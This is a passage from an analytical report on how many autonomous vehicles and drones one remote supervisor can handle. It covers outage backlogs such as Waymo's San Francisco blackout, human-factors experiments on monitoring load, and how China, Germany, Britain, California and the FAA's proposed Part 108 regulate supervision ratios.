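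A site-wide outage would be much harder to handle. If it stopped all 25 of one controller's trucks, and each needed a ten-minute check before it could safely restart, the checks would take more than four hours. To resume production sooner, the mine would need more field workers as well as more controllers, or its operators would be tempted to cut the checks short.

A lost connection stopped Vancouver's SkyTrain in 2014, and more controllers could not have restored it. During another stoppage a year later, even about 100 employees in the field were too few to reach every stalled train within 20 minutes.

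Waiting can also make a stoppage worse, as when metro passengers force the doors. In San Francisco, Waymo's waiting cars added to the congestion, which may have caused more of its cars to stop. The queue formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that waiting vehicles do not cause new requests. When they do, the backlog can grow even after the original problem has stopped spreading.

### What companies can do on the ground

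Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of needless requests. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information, so they request confirmation less often. One decision by staff can then replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. In the example of 50 simultaneous requests, removing four out of five would leave ten, one for each agent.

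The change also removes some human checks. Waymo has good reason to think its cars can handle dark signals, since they drove through thousands of them that day. But it has not said how often an agent told a car not to proceed, which would show how much protection the checks provided. In Austin, the human check made matters worse because the agent gave the car a wrong answer about a school bus.

#### Reserve staff

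Staffing for the worst few minutes is expensive. To help all 50 vehicles in the example at once, a company with a fleet of 200 would need 50 available agents, which would defeat the purpose of a high ratio of vehicles to agents.

On-call staff cost less but arrive later. If ten extra agents join the original ten after 15 minutes, when about 24 vehicles are still waiting, the larger team clears them in about four minutes. The whole backlog then takes 19 minutes to clear instead of 35. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, so even agents who took half an hour to log on could have helped.

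Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told a San Francisco hearing that the company's systems can provide more remote assistance as demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. His colleague Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to draw on a much larger workforce in an emergency.

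Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it plans staffing from past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That should work well for a busy Friday evening, but a citywide power cut is too rare to appear in the averages. Waymo also requires all its agents to recertify every six months, so reserve agents must keep their skills up to date, and the company cannot simply borrow office workers when requests surge.

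The company has four remote assistance centres and automatically moves work to another if one fails. This protects it against a power cut at a centre but does not increase the number of agents.

Getting staff to the cars is a separate problem. At the hearing, city supervisors and Waymo discussed whether workers from companies such as DoorDash could help stalled robotaxis, according to The Voice of San Francisco. These workers might be nearby when a car needs a door closed, but in a blackout they would be stuck in the same traffic.

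#### Taking vehicles out of service

A company can also stop accepting trips and park its cars. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It had begun to bring some back at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. The facilities a company relies on in an emergency may therefore fail for the same reason as its vehicles.

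Another defence is to limit how long a vehicle waits for an answer. Interiano told Senator Markey that if a remote specialist does not respond, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A similar rule might have kept some cars from blocking traffic at San Francisco's intersections, if they could have found somewhere to park without help.

Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that a robotaxi company could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake would be a harder test than the San Francisco power cut, because damaged roads could block the route to a depot while the mobile network was down.

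### Which defences work in the air

Wing's pilots can stop launches, but this reduces the number of drones in the air only gradually. If 30 drones are on evenly spaced 20-minute flights, 15 will still be flying ten minutes after the last launch.

Drones need reserve staff much closer at hand than robotaxis do. If each drone has 20 minutes of reserve flight time and each case takes four minutes, a supervisor who starts immediately can clear five drones, but one who logs on after 15 minutes can clear only one. Useful reserve staff would therefore be qualified people in the same building, doing work they can drop at once, such as training or planning.

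Reducing requests works better, because one command can divert every drone to a prepared site without a supervisor handling each one. But the drones may have to queue for the landing pad. If all 30 arrive together and the pad can take one a minute, the last lands after 30 minutes, ten minutes after its reserve has run out. Two pads would get them all down in 15 minutes. Slowing the drones to space out their arrivals might not help, because it keeps them in the air longer.

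If the network fails, the company also can't send that command. Each drone would need instructions stored on board, including a landing site that the company had not assigned to too many others. The company would also have to check whether its landing sites share a power supply with the network, because a blackout like San Francisco's could cut the drones' connection and the landing pads' lights and sensors at the same time.

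The company has the most control before take-off, when it decides how many drones may be in the air at once. Air traffic managers similarly hold flights on the ground to protect a busy sector. For an event that leaves the connection working, such as a storm that closes a landing site, a simple limit would be

drones in flight per supervisor = cases one supervisor can clear in time ÷ share of drones that need individual help

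If a supervisor can clear five cases and one drone in ten needs individual help, the supervisor can oversee at most 50 drones. The limit falls to 20 if one in four needs help, and to five if they all do. This proportion has to be measured during a failure that affects many drones at once, because a drone that almost never needs help in good weather may need it when its usual landing site closes. A company could measure it by closing a site without warning during trials and counting how many drones landed safely on their own.

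## How many vehicles one person can watch

A supervisor who has to notice trouble without an alert can run out of attention even when every vehicle is working normally, because looking at one vehicle means not looking at the others. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) reports estimates of two to twelve vehicles per supervisor and attributes the wide range to experiments that combined watching vehicles with fixing their problems. If participants also have to guide a vehicle out of trouble, the result depends heavily on how long that takes.

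### The Coventry experiment

Bogg and Birrell therefore tested only the task of watching. Each of their 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. The participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring, according to *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025), a reprint of the university's press release.

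*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a companion paper, describes the set-up. A 50-inch screen showed video from the front of each car as it drove around a simulated Coventry. Participants had to spot any car that was stuck or had stopped driving itself, and assign it to a standby driver. The standby driver was imaginary, so nobody had to resolve the problem.

Every problem involved a stationary car. The cars stopped for about 20 seconds on average, often for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights or a passenger getting in. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop meant to tempt the participant to step in. These stops averaged 51 seconds. In some, the car requested help. In others, it stayed put after the light turned green, stood behind blocked traffic at a junction, or stopped without explanation. At that rate, each participant saw about 36 of these longer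 stops over the four trials.

Besides the video, participants had a timer showing how long a car had been stationary and a short message giving the reason. The border of each picture was green while the car moved, amber if the stop was likely to be short, and red if the car's software could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

Participants were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. Moran reports an average response time of 13 seconds. With only three cars, some participants called for the standby driver unnecessarily.

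The published accounts disagree about how well one person can watch nine cars. Moran reports that performance "dropped considerably", while the paper's abstract says that participants could handle temporary surges of up to nine without significant degradation. Both can be true if the drop was too small to be statistically significant with 24 participants. The paper is the better source, but nobody watched nine cars for longer than 15 minutes, so it supports nine only as a brief peak.

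### How much the participants noticed for themselves

Participants called the standby driver 92 percent of the time when a car requested help, and left the car alone 94 percent of the time when it did not. Leaving it alone was correct in many of those cases, but the 94 percent also includes cars that were in trouble and had not requested help. Bogg and Birrell found that the car's message influenced decisions more than anything else. Participants were therefore partly checking the cars' own reports, which makes the experiment a weaker test of whether people notice problems unprompted than the figure of five suggests.

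The researchers also tested the effect of removing the amber warning, which normally appeared after a car had been stationary for ten seconds. In each trial, one car's last stop lasted much longer than ten seconds without the border changing colour. Participants intervened more often without the warning, both for the stops designed to prompt intervention (p = 0.004) and for ordinary ones (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed help.

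Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people that the car's software had registered the stop. That reassurance prevents needless interventions, but it may also discourage people from helping a car that needs help. The altered stop always came at the end, so practice or impatience may explain part of the difference.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (r = 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and could not be followed on the screen. Intervening after a long stop is reasonable with cars, but it would not help a drone supervisor notice an approaching helicopter while the drone flies normally.

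### Watching, then fixing

A real company would also have to employ the standby driver. Suppose each of the longer stops in the Coventry experiment took two minutes of that driver's time. Five cars with six such stops an hour each would need 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 minutes of work every hour. One driver would be busy all the time and requests would often have to wait, so five cars would need more than two people, including the person watching them. A mature fleet should need less help, because the experiment made problems frequent to keep participants engaged, but the Coventry figure of five still doesn't count the people who resolve the problems.

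In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide one to four simulated cars through roadworks. All the requests for guidance arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. As the number of cars rose from one to four, average workload rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale, and participants missed more requests.

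Participants also missed far more requests when they had to draw a car's path with a mouse than when they chose from paths the software suggested. At the default zoom, a car needed at least three choices or ten drawn segments to get through. Guiding four cars in two minutes therefore required an input at least every ten seconds with suggested paths, or every three seconds with drawn ones. The number of cars one person can handle can change a great deal with the software, even when the vehicles and the road stay the same.

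North Carolina State University's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026) gives a lower limit for watching. In it, Jing Feng, a psychologist at the university, says that people can monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. The university does not name the study behind this claim. The Coventry participants may have coped with more cars because timers and messages alerted them to some things they would otherwise have had to notice themselves.

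Feng also warns against giving one person two vehicles that are close together, since the same erratic driver could endanger both at once. A drone supervisor who covers one district can learn its weather and traffic, as an air traffic controller does with a sector, but a single helicopter could then threaten several of that supervisor's drones.

### The same trains and more work

New automation can also give supervisors more work from the same number of vehicles, as it did in a Dutch railway simulation. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) describe the simulation in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a study for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. The trains ran at GoA2, with a driver still on board.

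The simulation covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, including Schiphol Airport. On each of seven days, a team of two traffic controllers worked with a network controller and a driver in a simulated cab. Traffic controllers set routes and handle incidents, and the network controller replans and cancels trains. In the morning they ran today's railway, first with several late trains and then with a police incident and a broken switch. In the afternoon they repeated both scenarios with every train automated. After each session, they rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

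| Role | Late trains: today → automated | Disruption: today → automated |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| Train drivers | 3.3 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 3.2 |

The controllers' workload was significantly higher with automated trains overall (p = 0.01) and with late trains (p = 0.02), but not during the disruption.

The extra work came from a mismatch between the automation and the way the controllers work. Currently, when a train is late, a traffic controller changes the time at which its route will be set, without changing the timetable. The automated trains followed the planned times, so a network controller had to change the plan. The planning software did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, and both groups of controllers reported having to take more actions than before. They did not consider the system acceptable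 for daily use.

The order of the sessions probably hid some of the increase, because the controllers knew the scenarios by the afternoon and said they found them easier as a result. Unfamiliar software and simulator faults may have raised the ratings. Technical problems prevented Dressler and colleagues from analysing performance, so the study shows that controllers felt busier but not whether they missed anything. A drone company that installs new traffic software should measure its coordinators' workload again before giving them more aircraft.

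### Too little to do

By contrast, the train drivers named boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill as risks of automated driving. Dressler and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers of automated trains had too little to do.

Low workload makes problems harder to detect because people struggle to stay attentive when nothing happens. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect*, a paper on mental workload, links low workload to boredom, drowsiness and lapses of attention, which make errors more likely. A supervisor whose mind has wandered may be facing the screen when warning signs appear, but still has to work out what each vehicle is doing before acting.

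More capable automation can make this worse. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis in which people had less work and performed better in routine conditions as automation took over more of the task, but were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

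The participants in Coventry who watched three cars instead intervened too often. Their trial lasted only 15 minutes and something happened every few minutes, so they had little time to get bored. The same light load might lead to missed events late in a long shift, but the experiment did not test this.

Giving a bored supervisor more vehicles may not help much if the vehicles are reliable. Suppose drones make 20-minute flights and one flight in 200 has a problem, or one problem in every 67 hours of flying. A person watching five drones would see a problem about every 13 hours, and a person watching 30 would see one about every two hours. In Coventry, by contrast, a participant with five cars saw one of the longer stops about every two minutes. An aviation supervisor could therefore have too little to do even with more aircraft than one person can watch properly.

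*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study of control centres by the research organisation MITRE, recommends breaks or side tasks to keep staff focused during long shifts. Side tasks suit an agent who is waiting for a request, but they are riskier for someone who is supposed to be watching, because trouble may start while they are doing something else.

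Alerts that people can feel may be more useful. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied people who monitored ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. Participants who received touch cues rated their own awareness higher than those who had only a screen, without a rise in workload. But a touch cue can only warn of a hazard that a sensor or software has already detected. As such cues improve, the supervisor's job becomes more like answering requests.

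### Why five cars and 43 robotaxis are compatible

Waymo has 43 cars per remote agent, but its agents answer requests from a shared queue, so that ratio depends on how often its cars need help and how quickly an agent can answer. The Coventry experiment gave each participant a fixed set of cars and measured how many one person can watch at once.

If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 of them are moving at a time. If each person watched five cars, Waymo would need about 320 people on duty, compared with the 70 agents it reported. Waymo can use fewer people because it relies on its cars to detect when they need help.

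Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, write that some commercial plans assign more than 30 vehicles to one remote operator, and that the gap between what companies want and what may be appropriate is widening. Their concern is strongest where a company promises that someone is watching every vehicle. A company whose operators only answer requests from vehicles can reasonably exceed 30, provided it can show that its vehicles request help when they need it.

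### A watching ratio for aircraft

A flight coordinator who is responsible for noticing a type of problem needs a watching ratio, which is the number of aircraft in flight that one person can watch and still notice the problem in time. The coordinator doesn't need one for problems that the aircraft or ground software has been shown to detect on its own.

If the supervisor has to look at each aircraft in turn, time sets an upper limit:

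aircraft per person = (time before it is too late − time to decide and act) ÷ time per look

Suppose each look takes two seconds, and deciding on and sending a command takes 12 seconds. If a problem becomes dangerous after a minute, one person can watch at most (60 − 12) ÷ 2 = 24 aircraft. If it becomes dangerous after 20 seconds, the limit is four. If it becomes dangerous within 12 seconds, a supervisor cannot act in time even when watching only one aircraft. Real limits would be lower, because nobody can check every aircraft on schedule for a whole shift. At the 13-second average response from Coventry, a drone flying at Part 108's maximum speed would travel nearly 600 metres before its supervisor reacted.

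The calculation changes when a pilot can check many aircraft at once. Wing's pilots, for example, had one traffic display and one weather report for as many as 96 drones. A company therefore needs to work out the limit separately for each kind of problem.

| Trouble | What could detect it | Effect on the watching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Equipment at either end of the link | None, if an alarm sounds |
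| Crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position | Traffic software, or a supervisor at the display | Limits the area one person covers, unless software raises the alarm |
| Crewed aircraft that does not broadcast | Sensors on the drone or the ground | None, because the traffic display cannot show it |
| Worsening weather | Weather sensors, or a supervisor reading reports | Depends more on the number of areas than of drones |
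| Damage to one drone | The drone's sensors, or a supervisor checking its data | Limits the number of drones, unless their sensors detect it |

To show that an aircraft detects a fault by itself, a company can stage the fault repeatedly and count how often the aircraft fails to report it. If the aircraft reports the fault in all of 300 independent, realistic trials, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the aircraft misses fewer than 1 percent of such faults. With only 30 trials and no misses, the company could be equally confident only that the aircraft misses fewer than about 10 percent.

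The company should not assume that a supervisor will catch faults the aircraft fails to detect. The Coventry participants mostly left a car alone if it had not requested help, and a supervisor who has learned to trust an aircraft may do the same. If the company relies on supervisors as a backup, it should test them with the same staged faults, at the ratio it plans to use and near the end of a shift.

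## Fixed ratios or case-by-case approval

Staged faults and tests late in a shift can show how many vehicles a company's supervisors can handle, but a regulator still has to decide how much weight to give the results. It can set a maximum number of vehicles per person in its rules, as China has done for some robotaxis, or ask each company to show that its own staffing works. Germany, the United Kingdom and California are closer to the second approach, as is the FAA's proposal for drones.

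### Three cars per officer in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a taxi to run without company staff on board only if it is fully autonomous, stays in a designated area and has the city government's approval. The company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Buses must carry a safety officer, and in principle freight trucks must too.

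A remote safety officer has a broader job than a Waymo agent. Officers must know the routes, be able to take control of a car and handle emergencies. An officer who takes over one car can hardly attend to two others, so a low ratio of cars to officers makes more sense than it would for staff who only answer questions.

Officers need training in the technology, the transport service and traffic law, and the company must retrain them promptly when it changes the automated driving functions. The car must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or a failure of the automation, including any remote commands it received. The guidelines set no time limit for an officer's response.

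In addition to the ratio, China requires each company to write a safety plan before it starts service. The plan must cover staffing, risks and emergency measures, and professionals must review it. The company then submits the plan and a risk assessment to the local transport, traffic police and emergency authorities. Local transport departments may set stricter requirements than the national ones, so a city could demand one officer for every two cars. But the guidelines give a company no way to get approval for a fourth car per officer, however good its evidence.

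It is unclear how binding the ratio is. The guidelines are a trial version, and translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had found no final version by October 2025. Their terms also fit robotaxis awkwardly. China's national classification reserves "fully autonomous" for vehicles that can drive wherever a person could, while robotaxis keep to approved districts and would normally count as "highly" autonomous. The guidelines require a safety officer on board a highly autonomous taxi. Baidu nevertheless ran more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so the authorities there either read the clause more loosely or approved the cars under other rules.

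More detailed standards for the job are following. In January 2025 the China Academy of Transportation Sciences prepared a drafting note for an industry standard on how remote safety officers for robotaxis should work. The China Road Traffic Safety Association published another in September 2025 on the competence, training and assessment of vehicle safety staff. Such standards are voluntary unless an authority adopts them.

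### What a fixed number can enforce

An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting the people at the desks and the cars on the road, without understanding the software or trusting the company's data. The company also cannot negotiate a higher limit on a busy evening, when every extra car earns money.

In the mines that Chirgwin observed, one controller might cover another's trucks during a break. A legal cap on trucks per controller would often have made this a violation, and the mine would have had to stop some trucks or employ someone to cover breaks.

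A fixed ratio works only if the law states who and what to count. The Chinese guidelines do not specify whether the officers must be on duty or merely employed. Suppose a company has 300 cars and 100 officers. If the officers each work 40 hours a week and the company staffs its desks evenly day and night, about 24 are on duty at any time, and each supervises 12 or 13 cars. The company could claim to meet a limit of three cars per officer, even though each officer on duty has about four times that many.

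A fixed number also ignores how much work the vehicles create. Cruise's cars needed help at most 4 percent of the time in 2023. At that rate, three cars would give an officer who only answered requests about seven minutes of work an hour. The company would need the same number of officers if requests halved or doubled. A limit of three is much easier to defend if the officer has to watch the cars and be ready to drive them. The trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine was supervising only three bulldozers and still missed a collision.

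The cost depends heavily on which of these jobs the regulator has in mind. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 334 officers on duty at China's ratio and about 24 agents at Waymo's. Keeping 334 officers on duty day and night takes roughly 1,400 employees. That is a third of the drivers that 1,000 ordinary taxis would need for the same hours, so China's ratio would remove much, but not all, of the saving from automation.

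Even a strict ratio gives limited protection when many vehicles fail together. When 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, a ratio of one officer to three cars would have provided 33 officers, but they could not have moved any car that had lost its connection.

### Duties without a ratio in Germany and Britain

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let driverless vehicles run in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a safe state by itself, and the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately.

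The Act sets no ratio, but the duty to make immediate contact with passengers indirectly limits how many cars one supervisor can oversee. If a power cut stops six cars, one supervisor can't speak to all their passengers at the same time, so a company that takes the duty seriously has to plan for simultaneous stops. However, an authority may discover a shortage of supervisors only after such an incident, whereas it could find a breach of a fixed ratio during normal operation.

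German law is stricter on qualifications and records. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. The vehicle's owner must record when and how often a supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the connection delay, and any commands sent from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these records, but the public may not see them. The records are similar to the intervention rates that American companies refused to give Senator Markey.

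Britain has largely postponed the choice between a fixed ratio and case-by-case approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board will need a licence and will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. The Act sets no ratio and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, which the government planned to have working in the second half of 2027. Ministers could still set a ratio in those regulations or in the conditions of a licence.

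Unlike a ratio alone, making the company responsible for detecting cars in trouble also covers those that do not request help.

### California's rules for remote assistants

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the requirements for remote assistants and mentions no supervision ratio. A company must tell the DMV who its assistants are and train and certify them for their tasks. The assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers.

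The DMV first wanted every remote assistant to hold a dedicated permit. It later limited the permit to remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need an ordinary driving licence, and the DMV told the California Assembly that a foreign one counts. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore keep working, despite Markey's objection that they may not know American road rules.

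Limits on working hours are also uneven. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, like truckers in a cab, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit.

#### Thirty seconds for the fire brigade

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, so a general call centre can't take these calls. If each of the 31 calls that San Francisco made during its 2025 blackout had taken ten minutes, the total would have been about five hours of work, so a handful of dedicated staff could probably have met the new limit.

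A response-time limit lets the company choose how many people it needs and makes failure easy to measure. But this limit covers only requests from emergency officials, and the legislators' briefing lists no equivalent for requests from the cars. A company with a well-staffed phone line could therefore comply while its cars waited several minutes for help at an intersection.

When local officials close off an emergency area, the company must also direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This requirement is harder to meet with phone staff alone. One command to the whole fleet could meet it, so compliance depends on the company's software as much as its staffing.

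#### What the DMV can learn about staffing

Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies with driverless vehicles to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, what they can see and how they are trained. The description must include the average and longest delays on the connection, and the tests showing that remote assistance works despite those delays.

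The safety case may also state the expected fleet size. With the request rate and the time each request takes, the DMV could calculate the offered load and judge whether a company has enough staff. But the list of remote-operations details does not include the request rate, so the DMV may have to ask for it separately.

The new reporting rules have a similar gap. A company must report each "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report covers how long the car stood there, what staff tried first, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant and then drives on doesn't count. Nearly all of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended that way, so these reports would have shown little sign of the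 shortage of remote assistance.

#### Smaller fleets as a penalty

Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency workers, it had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

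If the DMV orders a company to shrink its fleet, each agent also has fewer cars to supervise, provided the company keeps its staff. Waymo had 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. With half the cars, it would have had about 21. The DMV could use this power after a failure like the blackout without deciding what the correct ratio is.

Robotaxi companies also need to satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

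### What Markey asked for and what followed

In a letter of 31 March 2026, Senator Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate companies' remote assistance operations, but he did not ask the federal government for a ratio. He wrote that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but that poor oversight could add new risks. In the accompanying report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that a car with nobody on board needs far more rigorous safeguards than one with a safety driver. That argument supports requirements that vary with the vehicle rather than a single ratio for all vehicles.

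Carrier Management (2026) reported that Markey was also working on a bill to restrict how companies use remote operators. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the investigation he requested.

NHTSA has since withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating driverless vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On 30 July it announced a package that included the first update of its automated driving guidance since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving* says the agency will release draft chapters for comment and combine them later. The new guidance is the nearest thing to a result from Markey's letter, though there is no sign that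 the letter prompted it, and companies do not have to follow guidance as they would a regulation.

In the same package, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. If Zoox reached 5,000 cars, it would need about 116 remote assistants on duty at Waymo's ratio and 1,667 at China's. The federal government approved the cars without publishing a view on which figure is closer to the right number.

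In July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, Mondaq reports. Depending on how Congress wrote it, companies in the programme might not have to meet requirements such as California's.

### Aviation's choice under Part 108

Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would assess an operator's plan to have one person supervise several aircraft, rather than set a single number of aircraft per flight coordinator. This would let the agency treat small drones over farmland differently from heavy ones over a town.

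The proposal does set fixed limits, but not on the supervision ratio. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk operations or a certificate for higher-risk ones. A permit would limit the aircraft's weight, the size of the fleet and the density of the population below, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Delivery drones could weigh up to 55 pounds and agricultural drones up to 1,320 pounds.

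A fleet limit can unintentionally cap the supervision ratio. An agricultural company with at most ten active aircraft and one coordinator cannot exceed ten to one. A second coordinator would lower the average to five to one, but the rule gives the company no reason to hire one. A permit that allows a larger fleet provides much less protection.

The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* suggests that the agency could issue permits quickly. A small company would welcome that, but it is hard to review staffing both quickly and carefully. To assess a plan for twenty drones per coordinator, an inspector would need to know what the coordinator must notice, how often the drones need help and what happens when several lose their link at once. An inspector with only a day would probably just read the company's own claims. The FAA could spend more time on certificates, or accept common standards for companies that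 use the same aircraft and software.

Training raises the same difficulty. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a company's operations supervisor would be responsible for making sure its staff are adequately trained. The first person to judge whether a coordinator is ready for more aircraft would therefore be a manager whose employer saves money if the answer is yes.

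The final rule may differ from the proposal. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) says the rule's contents were not public when the FAA sent it to the White House, and AVweb reported on 3 December that it was still under review. Until the FAA publishes it, companies cannot know whether it keeps the case-by-case approach, adds a ceiling or changes what they must prove.

### The regimes side by side

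| Regime | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Evidence required | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, driverless taxis | Three cars per remote safety officer | Transport ministry; cities can be stricter | Safety plan and risk assessment | Local authorities |
| Germany | No ratio; sets duties and qualifications | Federal law; authorities approve vehicle and area | Proof that the vehicle can reach a safe state alone | Federal authority, on demand |
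| United Kingdom | No ratio in the Act; companies need a licence | Ministers, through regulations | Fitness to run the service safely | Left to regulations |
| California | Time to answer emergency officials; fleet size as a penalty | DMV | Test miles and a safety case | DMV receives crash, stoppage and mileage reports |
| Proposed Part 108 | Fleet size, weight and population below, under permits | FAA | Operator's plan for several aircraft | Unsettled until the final rule |

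Most of the evidence goes to an authority, not the public. That may be enough to regulate one company, but outsiders can't easily check whether the authority is asking the right questions, and a new company can't easily learn what staffing has worked elsewhere. An authority could publish the ratio it approved and its conditions without revealing how the company's software works.

### A ceiling that rises with evidence

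A regulator could combine a fixed ratio with case-by-case approval by starting every company at a low ceiling and raising it when the company's reported requests, waiting times and incidents show that its staff are coping. California already uses parts of this method. A company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test them without a driver, and it can get a fleet restriction lifted by submitting data.

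Suppose the FAA initially limited delivery companies to five drones per coordinator and raised the limit once a company had shown that fewer than one flight in 100,000 ended with a serious request unanswered. After 300,000 flights without such a case, the FAA could be about 95 percent confident that the company met this standard. With 20-minute flights, each coordinator would oversee 15 flights an hour, so collecting the evidence would take 20,000 coordinator-hours. That would take five and a half months for a company with ten coordinators on duty 12 hours a day, and more than four years for a company with one.

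That would favour large companies, but the regulator could combine data from small ones that use the same aircraft, software and procedures. It could also accept simulator tests as part of the evidence. Wing's 2024 trials show that simulators can test ratios no regulator would yet allow in the air.

Good results at one ratio do not guarantee good results at the next, because waiting times rise faster than workload. If ten remote assistants shared requests from cars that each needed help 4 percent of the time, about 1 percent of requests would have to wait at ten cars per assistant, 10 percent at fifteen and 41 percent at twenty. A regulator that raised the limit by two or three vehicles at a time, rather than doubling it, and required a fresh period of reporting after each increase could see the trend while it was still easy to reverse.

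The regulator should also ask for the longest waits instead of the average, and compare them with the time each vehicle had left. If 99 drones get help in five seconds and one waits 20 minutes, the average is 17 seconds, but the last drone may have run out of energy. The regulator should define when a wait begins, too. May Mobility has a point that companies count remote sessions differently, but a regulator is well placed to solve that problem by writing a common definition.

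#### The incentive to stop asking

If companies are allowed more vehicles per supervisor when those vehicles request help less often, they have a reason to program the vehicles to make fewer requests. Some requests are unnecessary, and Waymo was probably right to reduce its checks at dark traffic lights. But a change that stopped a drone from reporting a weak motor would also reduce the number of requests.

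Request rates therefore need to be checked against a measure that a company cannot improve by making its vehicles request help less often. Staged faults could provide that measure, as could a count of incidents in which a vehicle was in difficulty but did not request help. California's reports of immobilised cars would include some of these incidents. The count should also include aircraft that land safely at the wrong site, because such a landing may be the only sign that the software misjudged something.

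Months without incidents are also weak evidence because they may not test a company's response to a widespread failure. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before the San Francisco blackout exposed the shortage of remote assistance. A drone company could pass every monthly review and still be unprepared for a network failure that affects half its fleet, so raising the ceiling should also depend on a drill that simulates an outage or closes a landing site without warning.

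#### When the ceiling should fall

The regulator would also have to be willing to lower the number, and it would again face commercial pressure. Once a company has built its business around twenty drones per coordinator, going back to ten means cutting its flights or doubling its coordinators at short notice. It will have good lawyers to contest the change and customers who expect their deliveries.

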